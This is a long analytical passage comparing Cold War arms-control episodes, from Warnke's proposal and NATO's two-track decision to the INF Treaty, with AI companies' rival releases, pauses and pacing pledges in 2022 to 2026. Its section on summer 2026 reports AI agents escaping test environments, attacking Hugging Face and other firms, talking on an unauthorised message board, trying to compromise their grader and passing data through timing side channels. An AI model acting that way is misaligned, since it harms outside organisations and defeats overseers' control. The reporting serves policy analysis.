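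In his 1975 essay *Apes on a Treadmill*, Warnke proposed reciprocal restraint instead. The United States would suspend many of its new weapons programmes. If the Soviet Union responded by freezing its own build-up, the United States would take further steps. Otherwise, the United States could resume building. This is tit-for-tat, with the United States cooperating first after years of building by both sides.

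Time's *The Detente Dilemma* reports that Kissinger answered the general idea by saying there had never been any proof that the Soviet Union would follow American restraint. That is true, but the lack of proof was as much a reason to try a short pause as to reject one. In 1972 Kissinger's office had not expected the new submarine before 1978 at the earliest, so a pause of a few months in 1975 would have delayed it only slightly. Satellites would have shown whether the Soviet Union was still digging silos.

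The trial's timing made it a weak test. By 1975 the United States had finished deploying Minuteman III, and the Soviet Union had been deploying its own MIRVs for only about a year. A freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind in warheads, just as Johnson's 1964 proposal would have kept it behind in missiles. A Soviet leader willing to accept equality could still have refused the freeze, so the Americans would have learned little about his intentions from a refusal. The same offer would have been a much fairer test in the spring of 1969, when the United States had flown only a handful of MIRV tests and the Soviet Union none.

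## NATO's two-track decision, 1979 to 1987: deploying while negotiating

SALT I limited missiles that could fly between the United States and the Soviet Union, but not shorter-range missiles, including hundreds that the Soviet Union had aimed at Western Europe. In the second half of the 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing these with a much better missile, which NATO called the SS-20. NATO responded in December 1979 with a two-track approach, under which it would deploy new American missiles in Europe from 1983 unless talks removed the need for them. The talks failed, NATO began deploying in 1983, and in 1987 the superpowers agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of this kind.

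### Why the SS-20 worried Western Europe

The SS-20 was mobile, carried several warheads, and was more accurate than the missiles it replaced. It could reach all of Western Europe but not the American mainland, and NATO had no land-based missile in Europe with a similar range. If the Soviet Union used SS-20s, the United States might have had to respond with missiles launched from its own territory, and an American president might have decided not to risk retaliation against American cities. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, complained in a speech in October 1977 that the SALT negotiators had "forgotten" these missiles, as Gassert, Geiger and Wentker recount in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*.

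It is unclear whether the SS-20 was itself a reaction to Western plans. Savranskaya and Blanton point out in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the Soviet Union decided to deploy it while Western governments were discussing new nuclear weapons for Europe. But they also cite Vitaly Kataev, a senior official in the Communist Party department that oversaw the arms industry. He said the defence minister and three party secretaries made the decision without expert advice, under heavy pressure from missile designers and factories. The archives of the Soviet General Staff, which might settle the question, remain closed.

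On 12 December 1979, NATO's foreign and defence ministers decided to deploy 572 single-warhead American missiles, made up of 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 slower cruise missiles. They also agreed to withdraw 1,000 older American warheads from Europe. In their communiqué, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, the ministers blamed the Soviet build-up and said they aimed to prevent an arms race in Europe.

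President Carter's administration was slow to support deploying these missiles and eventually did so for political and diplomatic reasons, according to the National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*. The SS-20 therefore changed what the United States built largely by making its allies doubt American protection. Gassert and colleagues think the decision was at least as much about the alliance's credibility as about the Soviet threat. They also quote the historian Oliver Barton's view that for Britain, which wanted the new missiles anyway, arms control was "the price, not the prize."

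### A threat with a date

NATO announced which missiles it would deploy, how many and in what year, so Soviet leaders could weigh a compromise against the chance that voters in the host countries would stop the deployment. When Nixon used Safeguard as a bargaining chip, he did not announce which Soviet concession would stop it, or when it would be too late to make one.

Suppose Soviet leaders value keeping their SS-20s and facing no new American missiles at 10 points, a compromise at 6, and deployment by both sides at 2. Refusing the compromise and waiting is then better for them on average if the chance that protest stops the American deployment is above one half. If they expect a similar compromise to be available after the deployment, worth 5 points because of the delay, waiting is better if that chance is above one fifth. A deadline therefore puts much less pressure on a rival that can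 get nearly the same deal after it passes.

Soviet leaders had good reason to think protest might succeed. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated against the missiles, and several host governments faced elections before the deployment date. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) describes Moscow as betting on a split among those governments. American officials shared this view, and the White House paper *Soviet Public Diplomacy on INF* (Reagan Library, 1983) predicted that the Soviet Union would try to stop the deployment entirely rather than settle for reducing or delaying it.

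### The zero option and the walk in the woods

President Reagan announced the American offer on 18 November 1981, shortly before talks opened in Geneva. Under this "zero option", the United States would cancel its missiles, none of which it had deployed yet, if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and two older types, the SS-4 and SS-5. In 1982 the Soviet Union had 333 SS-20s and 280 of the older missiles, according to Time's *In a bid for European support, Moscow drops hints of a compromise*.

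Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* draws on interviews with officials who disagreed about the purpose of this offer. Thomas Graham of the American arms control agency said the officials behind it wanted the talks to fail so that the deployment could go ahead. Others denied this, but Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who wrote the proposal, recalled that the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had resisted it because he feared the Soviet Union would accept.

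On 16 July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze for the United States and Yuli Kvitsinsky for the Soviet Union, tried to find a compromise on their own during what became known as the "walk in the woods" near Geneva. Nitze suggested that the United States give up the Pershing II and limit its cruise missiles in return for sharp cuts in SS-20s. Both governments rejected the plan. Edward Rowny, the general who led the American side in separate talks on strategic weapons, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that Moscow had rejected it first.

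Rowny was relieved, because he believed that without the Pershing IIs the United States would never have obtained a satisfactory treaty. The eventual treaty went much further than Nitze's plan. But nobody in 1982 could have counted on a Soviet leader like Gorbachev, and the plan would have reduced the SS-20s years earlier and kept the Pershings out of Europe.

In March 1983 Reagan set the zero option aside and proposed equal numbers of missiles on both sides. The Soviet Union still refused to accept any American missiles. In October its leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut the SS-20s facing Europe from 243 to about 140 and to stop adding to the 117 in Asia, but only if NATO cancelled its whole deployment. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* reports that Kvitsinsky then encouraged Nitze to propose equal reductions. Washington told Nitze to reject this idea as well. The next day Soviet ambassadors in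 five West European capitals delivered letters presenting the idea as Nitze's own.

The deadline passed without an agreement, and when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out. The strategic talks also stopped in December, with no date set for resuming. Time's figures imply that the Soviet Union had increased its SS-20s from 333 to 360 during the negotiations.

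The dispute also caused political trouble for NATO's governments. In *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, Geiger writes that Helmut Kohl's government in West Germany came to power because of the controversy over carrying out the decision, although Kohl's predecessor, Schmidt, had been one of the decision's main supporters. The Netherlands put off its decision on deployment until 1985.

### How dangerous was 1983?

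The Pershing II was more alarming than the cruise missile because it was faster. The Soviet Union and Western peace campaigners gave its flight time as 5 to 8 minutes, while NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20. West German diplomats worked out in 1983 that the lower figure was the time left to react once Soviet-bloc surveillance had confirmed a launch, which took about 10 minutes according to Gassert and colleagues. American specialists thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy for a surprise strike on the Soviet leadership, but Soviet officials, including Gorbachev later, never believed them.

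Two incidents that autumn are central to the claim that the superpowers came close to war. On 26 September Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a warning centre, received a computer warning that the United States had launched missiles. He suspected an error and did not pass the warning on. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* describes warnings during the exercise that Soviet forces had gone on high nuclear alert. Leonard Perroots, an American general, chose not to respond with an alert of his own, and may have prevented a war.

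Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, rejects the view, accepted by many scholars, that Soviet leaders feared the Able Archer 83 exercise was cover for a real attack. Miles argues that Project RYaN, the Soviet intelligence programme that supposedly set off the panic, was far from operational at the time, and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise fairly calmly. Even the dates of the exercise have been disputed. *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), a letter on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, uses an American air force report to correct a scholar's dates.

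Miles's evidence makes it unlikely that the Soviet Union was about to attack, but with the General Staff's archives closed, nobody can rule out alarm among a few senior commanders. The Petrov incident is in some ways more worrying because its danger didn't depend on what Soviet leaders believed about Able Archer. The two-track decision didn't cause that false alarm, which concerned missiles from the United States and came two months before the Pershings arrived. But a similar false alarm about a Pershing would have left an officer like Petrov far less time to question the warning.

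### From the walkout to the treaty

Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power. The following January he proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons in stages, starting with medium-range missiles in Europe and half of all strategic weapons. The plan came from the Soviet General Staff, led by Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev. Gorbachev meant it seriously, but according to Savranskaya and Blanton, the General Staff thought the United States would almost certainly refuse, much as some of Reagan's officials had expected the Soviet Union to refuse the zero option. If the United States did accept, the Soviet Union would be rid of the Pershings and keep its advantage in conventional forces.

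At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev largely accepted Reagan's terms on medium-range missiles. He dropped the Soviet demand to count British and French weapons, which had blocked the talks for years. But he offered this only as part of a package that also limited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a partly space-based missile defence. Reagan refused to limit SDI, and the summit ended without an agreement.

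On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev separated medium-range missiles from the rest of the package. In April he agreed to give up shorter-range missiles as well, including the new SS-23, or Oka. The Soviet Union had tested the Oka only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500, and Akhromeyev strongly opposed including it. Gorbachev did not invite him to the meeting with George Shultz, the American secretary of state, until that part of the discussion was over. The defence minister, Sergey Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot landed a small plane in central Moscow, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov.

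American concerns about the range of the Oka missile had some basis. A Soviet document from October 1987 gives a range of up to 600 kilometres for one version and recommends not telling the United States.

West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles, which had American warheads, were the last major obstacle. In August Kohl promised to dismantle them once the superpowers had eliminated their own missiles. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987.

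### What inspectors counted and what the treaty left alone

The treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692, which Gassert and colleagues break down as follows:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Over 1,000 km** | 234 Pershing II, 443 cruise missiles | 654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5, 80 cruise missiles |
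| **500 to 1,000 km** | 169 Pershing IA | 718 SS-12, 239 SS-23 (Oka) |
| **Total** | 846 | 1,846 |

The INF Treaty's inspection rules were new. Under SALT I, each country had relied mainly on its own satellites to check compliance. Now the two governments exchanged detailed lists of their missiles and sites, and inspectors visited to check the lists and watch the destruction. The Soviet Union had long treated inspectors as spies, but in April 1987 Gorbachev offered Shultz more thorough inspections than the United States was prepared to accept, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). Many missiles were based in allied countries, so inspections required those countries' consent, as Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

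Unlike most of the limits in SALT I, the INF Treaty removed weapons that both countries had already paid for and deployed. But it covered only 3 to 4 per cent of all nuclear weapons, left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft, and let both countries keep the warheads. The United States was already preparing to reuse the Pershing II's warhead in a bomb by 1990.

### Missiles, Gorbachev or protesters?

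Many Western officials credited the deployment with bringing about the treaty. *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, which collects diplomats' recollections, attributes the treaty largely to NATO's unity, Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet wish to be rid of the Pershing IIs. Soviet records support the last point. While preparing for Reykjavik, Gorbachev told colleagues that the Pershing IIs were like "a gun pressed to our temple", and he used almost the same image in his memoirs. The same fear led Soviet generals to support a treaty on medium-range missiles, even though many objected to giving up the Oka missile.

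The missiles gave the Soviet Union something to gain from a treaty, but it refused to negotiate for more than a year after the walkout. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that "Reagan's belligerence backfired" by making Soviet leaders prepare for a long confrontation.

Gorbachev's own choices explain more about the final terms. His General Staff had agreed to eliminate medium-range missiles only in exchange for limits on SDI, and had not agreed to give up the Oka. The best evidence for his reasons is a memorandum that his adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote on 25 February 1987, the day before the Politburo decided to separate the missiles from the package. Yakovlev argued that Reagan had less than two years left in office and that a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened him. He concluded that Gorbachev needed a quick success first if he wanted a larger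 treaty on strategic weapons while Reagan was president. He said little about Soviet security. By then Soviet scientists had also persuaded Gorbachev that SDI was unlikely to work, so he gave up less by no longer tying the missiles to it.

Wittner argues that the protesters influenced American policy. Reagan recalled that the zero option "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". On the night the zero option was announced, another American official told a peace campaigner, "we got the idea from your banners". Shultz later said that European voters would not have accepted the missiles unless they believed the United States was negotiating honestly. Protest influenced the Soviet side too. Gorbachev told the Politburo that separating the missiles from the package would be a response to world opinion, and Yakovlev wanted a new initiative to offset the bad publicity from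 the Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing.

The protesters did not stop the deployment, and before November 1983 they probably gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait. They had a larger effect later, through the zero option, which Western governments had adopted partly to calm them. Some of those governments had expected it to fail. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, admitted that she had gone along with it hoping the Soviet Union would never accept. When Gorbachev did accept, Shultz thought that backing out would be "political dynamite". The White House had been in a similar position in 1970, after offering to limit missile defences to the two capitals, but this time the offer had been public for more than five years.

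Gorbachev might have cut the SS-20s even if NATO had never deployed, since he later made large cuts in other forces without waiting for a treaty. But the United States would have had no Pershings to remove in return, and he would have found it harder to persuade his generals. Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, faced the same American missiles and made no such deal. So the deployment probably helped produce the treaty, but NATO could not have relied on it to do so by any particular date.

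### The end of the treaty

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new land-based cruise missile, which Russia denied. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Inspections had stopped in 2001, so for the treaty's last 18 years each country had to rely on its own intelligence to catch violations. Even the earlier inspections might have missed a new missile at an undeclared site.

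China was another reason for leaving the treaty. The treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union's successors, so China was free to build the missiles they had given up. Western negotiators had treated this as a minor issue in 1987, but by 2019, as Gassert and colleagues note, both the United States and Russia saw the treaty as an obstacle to responding to China.

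## AI companies, 2022 to 2026: responses to rivals' releases and pauses

Frontier AI companies can respond to a rival's product within weeks, while a Cold War government could take years to respond to a rival's missile. AI executives also sometimes publicly admit that a rival's product changed their plans, which makes their companies' reactions easier to document. But the companies release new models so often that many apparent reactions are probably coincidences.

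### Reactions to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini 3

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had shown in 2021 but let only a limited number of people try. In mid-December CNBC reported that Google executives were still telling staff the company had to be more cautious than a start-up, because wrong answers could damage its reputation. According to the New York Times, managers had declared a "code red" by the end of the month. The newspaper reported in January that Google planned to show more than 20 AI products in 2023 and to speed up its ethical reviews of them. In February Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA.

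Google's stated policy changed within weeks, which is good evidence that it was reacting to ChatGPT. ChatGPT changed Google's decisions about when to release the results of its research and how much risk to accept, but it did not cause the research behind Bard, which was years old. ChatGPT may also have affected later research, since Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023, but a merger of that size could have had several causes.

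In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, and let anyone download it. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that his company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but that release was already scheduled when R1 appeared. Altman had announced in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, and he had confirmed the schedule three days before R1's release.

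DeepSeek had more influence on two other OpenAI decisions. OpenAI had been hiding most of its models' reasoning from users. On the day the company released o3-mini, Altman promised to show much more of it and credited R1. He also said that OpenAI needed a different policy on open models, although this was not its highest priority. That August the company released gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. R1 had less effect on spending. Microsoft had announced before R1 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year, and it kept to the plan even though R1 seemed to show that a good model could be built cheaply.

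Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and in early December OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" of his own. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) describes this as a response to Gemini overtaking ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and adds that OpenAI took resources away from planned products. According to press reports on Altman's memo, these included advertising and assistants for shopping and health.

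OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer business, told reporters that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red had helped but did not explain the date. She had an interest in making OpenAI look unhurried, but her account is plausible because three weeks is very little time to develop a new model. The postponed products are better evidence of a reaction than GPT-5.2 itself. A comparison of OpenAI's total spending before and after would probably not have shown the postponements, as Cold War budget totals do not show money moving from one weapon to another.

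### Why release dates prove so little

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of more than 50 tests into an index of how capable each model is. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead through June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

These numbers show close competition, but they exaggerate how often the lead changed. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small. GPT-5.2 scored 153.75 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.43, with margins of error several points wide, so the two were practically tied. Sometimes one OpenAI model also overtook another, as when GPT-5 replaced o3-pro in August 2025.

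Suppose four companies each release a model every 16 weeks, on independently set schedules. After any release, each of the three rivals has a one in four chance of releasing a model within the next four weeks. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58 per cent. More than half of all releases would therefore appear to draw a quick response from a rival, even though no company was responding to another.

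Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026. Neither company could have built its model in response to the other's launch, though one may have chosen its date with the other in mind. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Opus 4.6, and many people on social media called it a cheaper alternative. But Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* notes that there was no suggestion that Z.ai had borrowed from Anthropic's model.

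Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that companies now make much of their progress by refining models they already have, and can release a new variant every week or two. A company can therefore still respond to a rival within weeks by adjusting or releasing a model, but not by training a new one from scratch. An observer needs to know what the company had planned before to show that it did respond, as with o3-mini.

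Launch dates also can't show whether a company was reacting to a forecast, for example by training a model because it expected its rivals to have a better one in a year.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some companies have stated in advance how they might respond to a rival's release. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. A new clause allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

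This clause is a limited form of tit-for-tat. It lets a company answer a rival's carelessness with a lesser degree of its own, much as Axelrod recommended a response slightly smaller than the provocation. Without that limit, two companies could keep using each other as an excuse to weaken their protections. Even with it, if every company had such a clause and one newcomer released a dangerous model with almost no protection, the others could all weaken theirs until they were only a little better than the newcomer's, provided they judged that the overall risk would not rise much. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

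Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training or delay releases when its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Qi, Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival laboratories kept going. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

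Kaplan's argument is strong if rivals would carry on regardless, but weaker if some of them would stop once they saw Anthropic stop. A company cannot find out whether they would without trying a pause. The condition about a lead is also hard to meet, because the leading model usually stays in front for about seven weeks and few companies can be confident that they are far enough ahead to pause.

### The incidents of summer 2026

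The pauses of 2026 followed a series of accidents in which AI models attacked real computer systems during tests. In July, about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. The agents also tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that four other services, which OpenAI did not name, were also hacked.

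Other companies then disclosed incidents of their own, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack. On 30 July Anthropic announced that a review of 141,000 test runs had found attacks by Claude on three organisations. On 5 August Meta disclosed an attack by its Muse model. Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

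Because of Google's delay of about four months, people outside the company did not learn of the accident until September. Even if rivals or regulators had agreed to respond to such accidents, they could not have started before then.

### Who paused, and what rivals did next

The table lists the main pauses and delays of 2026 by the date they became public. The details come from the companies' posts and from press reports, including KTVU's on GPT-6.1 Astra and ETV Bharat's on Meta. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns from vast amounts of text.

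| Made public | What the company held back | Reason it gave | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: two weeks of RL on models meant for release; its largest planned RL run, until 28 August | Hugging Face attack; hacking ability of its coming model, Astra | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| 31 August | Anthropic: outside cyber tests, and riskier RL environments for several weeks | Improving alignment and security | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
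| 15 September | Meta: launch of a Muse model | Safety and security | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| 25 September | OpenAI: training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models, until 1 October | An agent in training got onto the internet | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
| 28 September | OpenAI: October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Rivals signed a White House accord on 29 September |
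| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next Claude model, from November to January | A higher standard of safety | Too recent to judge |

OpenAI's August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), attributes the first pause to the company's own incident and to signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. It mentions no rival. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. But smaller-scale training continued throughout the pause.

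The September pause followed another escape, in which an agent that OpenAI was training in a supposedly closed environment reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI spotted the problem on 20 September, while NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the breach itself to 2 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that the pause was the company's second in three months.

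OpenAI restarted on 1 October with its most advanced models cut off from the live internet, so they now practise on stored copies of web pages. During the pause and the weeks before it, the company had used other agents to look for weaknesses in its defences. These agents found flaws in almost every service that still offered a limited connection. In one experiment, agents passed information between separate environments through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory.

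### Did any pause answer another?

The best candidate for a response to a rival's pause is Anthropic's, which it made public 13 days after OpenAI's. But Anthropic had disclosed its own three attacks a month earlier, which gave it enough reason to act whatever OpenAI did. Meta had also had an incident before it delayed Muse. The simplest explanation for the timing is that several companies were testing similar models in environments with similar weaknesses and discovered this at about the same time.

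OpenAI announced its first pause, a two-week stop, only after it had ended, so no rival could match it while it lasted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each still released or announced a major model within about three weeks of another company's pause. These models were probably finished or nearly finished, and their release doesn't prove that the companies were training the next ones at full speed. However, the record contains no clear case of a company slowing down because a rival had. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* presented the two companies as heading in opposite directions in August.

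Rivals' accidents seem to have influenced AI companies more than rivals' pauses did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the Hugging Face attack when he called in September for the whole industry to slow down. A company has good reason to learn from a competitor's accident because its own models may do the same thing, but it learns less from a competitor's pause and may see it as a chance to get ahead.

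The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November differs from the others. Amodei said that no specific incident prompted it and that he wanted the company to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay will last at least six weeks, nearly as long as the median lead on Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic could plausibly miss a turn in the lead. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

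Because Amodei urged other companies to slow down too, this delay comes closer than any of the earlier pauses to Osgood's scheme, in which one side announces a limited concession, carries it out and invites a response. The concession is modest, since Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November and part of the delay had passed before anyone outside the company heard of it. Anthropic was also financially comfortable, having raised $81 billion in a record stock market flotation 11 days earlier. A matching delay at OpenAI or Google, with no new accident to explain it, would be the first good evidence that restraint by one AI company can produce restraint by another.

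### The September pledges and the White House accord

In July 2026, senior staff from several leading laboratories signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. The signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). This is first-hand evidence that rivals affect the pace of work, even when no single release can be tied to another.

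In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that the companies slow down together, starting by placing independent evaluators inside each of them. The same day, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals. Altman also promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

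The executives responded quickly, but mostly to an essay rather than to an act of restraint. They gave up little by agreeing in public, and none of them set a date or a limit. Altman's promise was the most specific, and outsiders seem to have looked closely at OpenAI's systems afterwards. According to NDTV, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported in early October that they had found several new vulnerabilities there. But METR had already investigated the Hugging Face attack in August, before Amodei's essay, so the September pledge may not have been the reason METR had access.

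*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied to Amodei without endorsing the call to slow down. Zuckerberg pointed to the delay of Muse and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, since a company could hold back a model by itself when it had a reason to. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused that summer without any agreement, which partly supports him, but they did so after their models had attacked other organisations. A company that waits for its own accident before pausing does not protect the public from the first one, and it may not discover that accident for months.

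The Trump administration was unsympathetic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the president calling the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Yet on 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

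Meta had stayed out of the September pledges but joined the accord, probably because the accord committed companies to less. Controls and auditors might catch an escaping agent sooner, but they do not limit how fast a company trains its next model, and auditors would have no agreed pace to check. Unlike the SALT agreements, the accord has no numerical limits, so it is hard to say what would violate it.

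### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Unlike missile agreements between governments, a pacing agreement between AI companies is open to challenge under the Act. Holland & Knight explain that a court could treat it as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the executives' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make paid subscriptions worth less. They say the agreement began with the employees' letter in July. Huamani notes that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust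 laws* (2026), they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

To win, the subscribers must distinguish an agreement from separate decisions, much as a historian of arms races must. American courts do not treat similar behaviour by competitors as proof of an agreement, because each competitor may have had its own reasons. Four laboratories that each slowed after an accident of their own would look much like four that had secretly promised to slow. The public exchange of 12 September helps the subscribers, since it looks like an offer and several acceptances. But Anthropic released a new flagship model ten days later and Google announced one the following week, which helps the defence by making it harder to show that customers lost anything.

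If there was an agreement, a safety motive might not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids led to unsafe buildings. It held that the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to argue that competition itself is dangerous. The AI companies could reply that they want common safety standards, not higher prices, and competition lawyers disagree about how a court would rule. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research, offers only partial protection.

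Amodei saw the difficulty and suggested that the government mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, called the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse and argues that the companies can hold properly structured safety talks without one. These suspicions have some basis, because the leading companies would gain from any arrangement that stopped them spending so heavily to overtake each other. But a slowdown can benefit the companies and still make the public safer, so their motives don't settle whether it is a good idea.

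Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. That is right for embedded evaluators, which each company can accept alone, but more doubtful for a shared limit on training. A company can safely slow down on its own and hope its rivals follow, but it takes a legal risk if it asks a competitor for a promise in return or agrees with one on what counts as a breach. The law therefore discourages the part of tit-for-tat that makes it work best, which is telling the rival what you will do if it cooperates.

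In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants in the subscribers' case, which was still at an early stage (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). By then a group of nonprofits had made the opposite complaint. On 12 November they sued the same four companies and Meta in a California state court, asking it to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). If the nonprofits won, the companies would probably have an answer to the subscribers, because they would be stopping under a court order and not by agreement with their rivals.

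## Models and an experiment on racing and holding back in AI

AI companies that kept going when a rival paused in 2026 may have had no reason to pause too, or they may have had a reason but too little trust in their rivals. Economists' models help distinguish these explanations. Most assume that companies care only about profit, so any restraint the models predict doesn't depend on good intentions.

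### When followers give up or overtake

The older models are about patents. Suppose an invention takes ten months of work costing 5 a month, and the patent is worth 60. A firm working alone makes a profit of 10. If two firms work at the same top speed and one has a one-month head start, the other will finish second and earn nothing, so it does better to stop at once. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that under some conditions even a tiny head start is enough to make the other firm drop out.

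A follower has a reason to continue if it can still overtake the leader, either through a lucky discovery or by speeding up for a while before the leader notices. In the second case, the race continues because the leader detects the follower's effort late. If the leader could see that effort at once, it would respond in time, so the follower wouldn't try.

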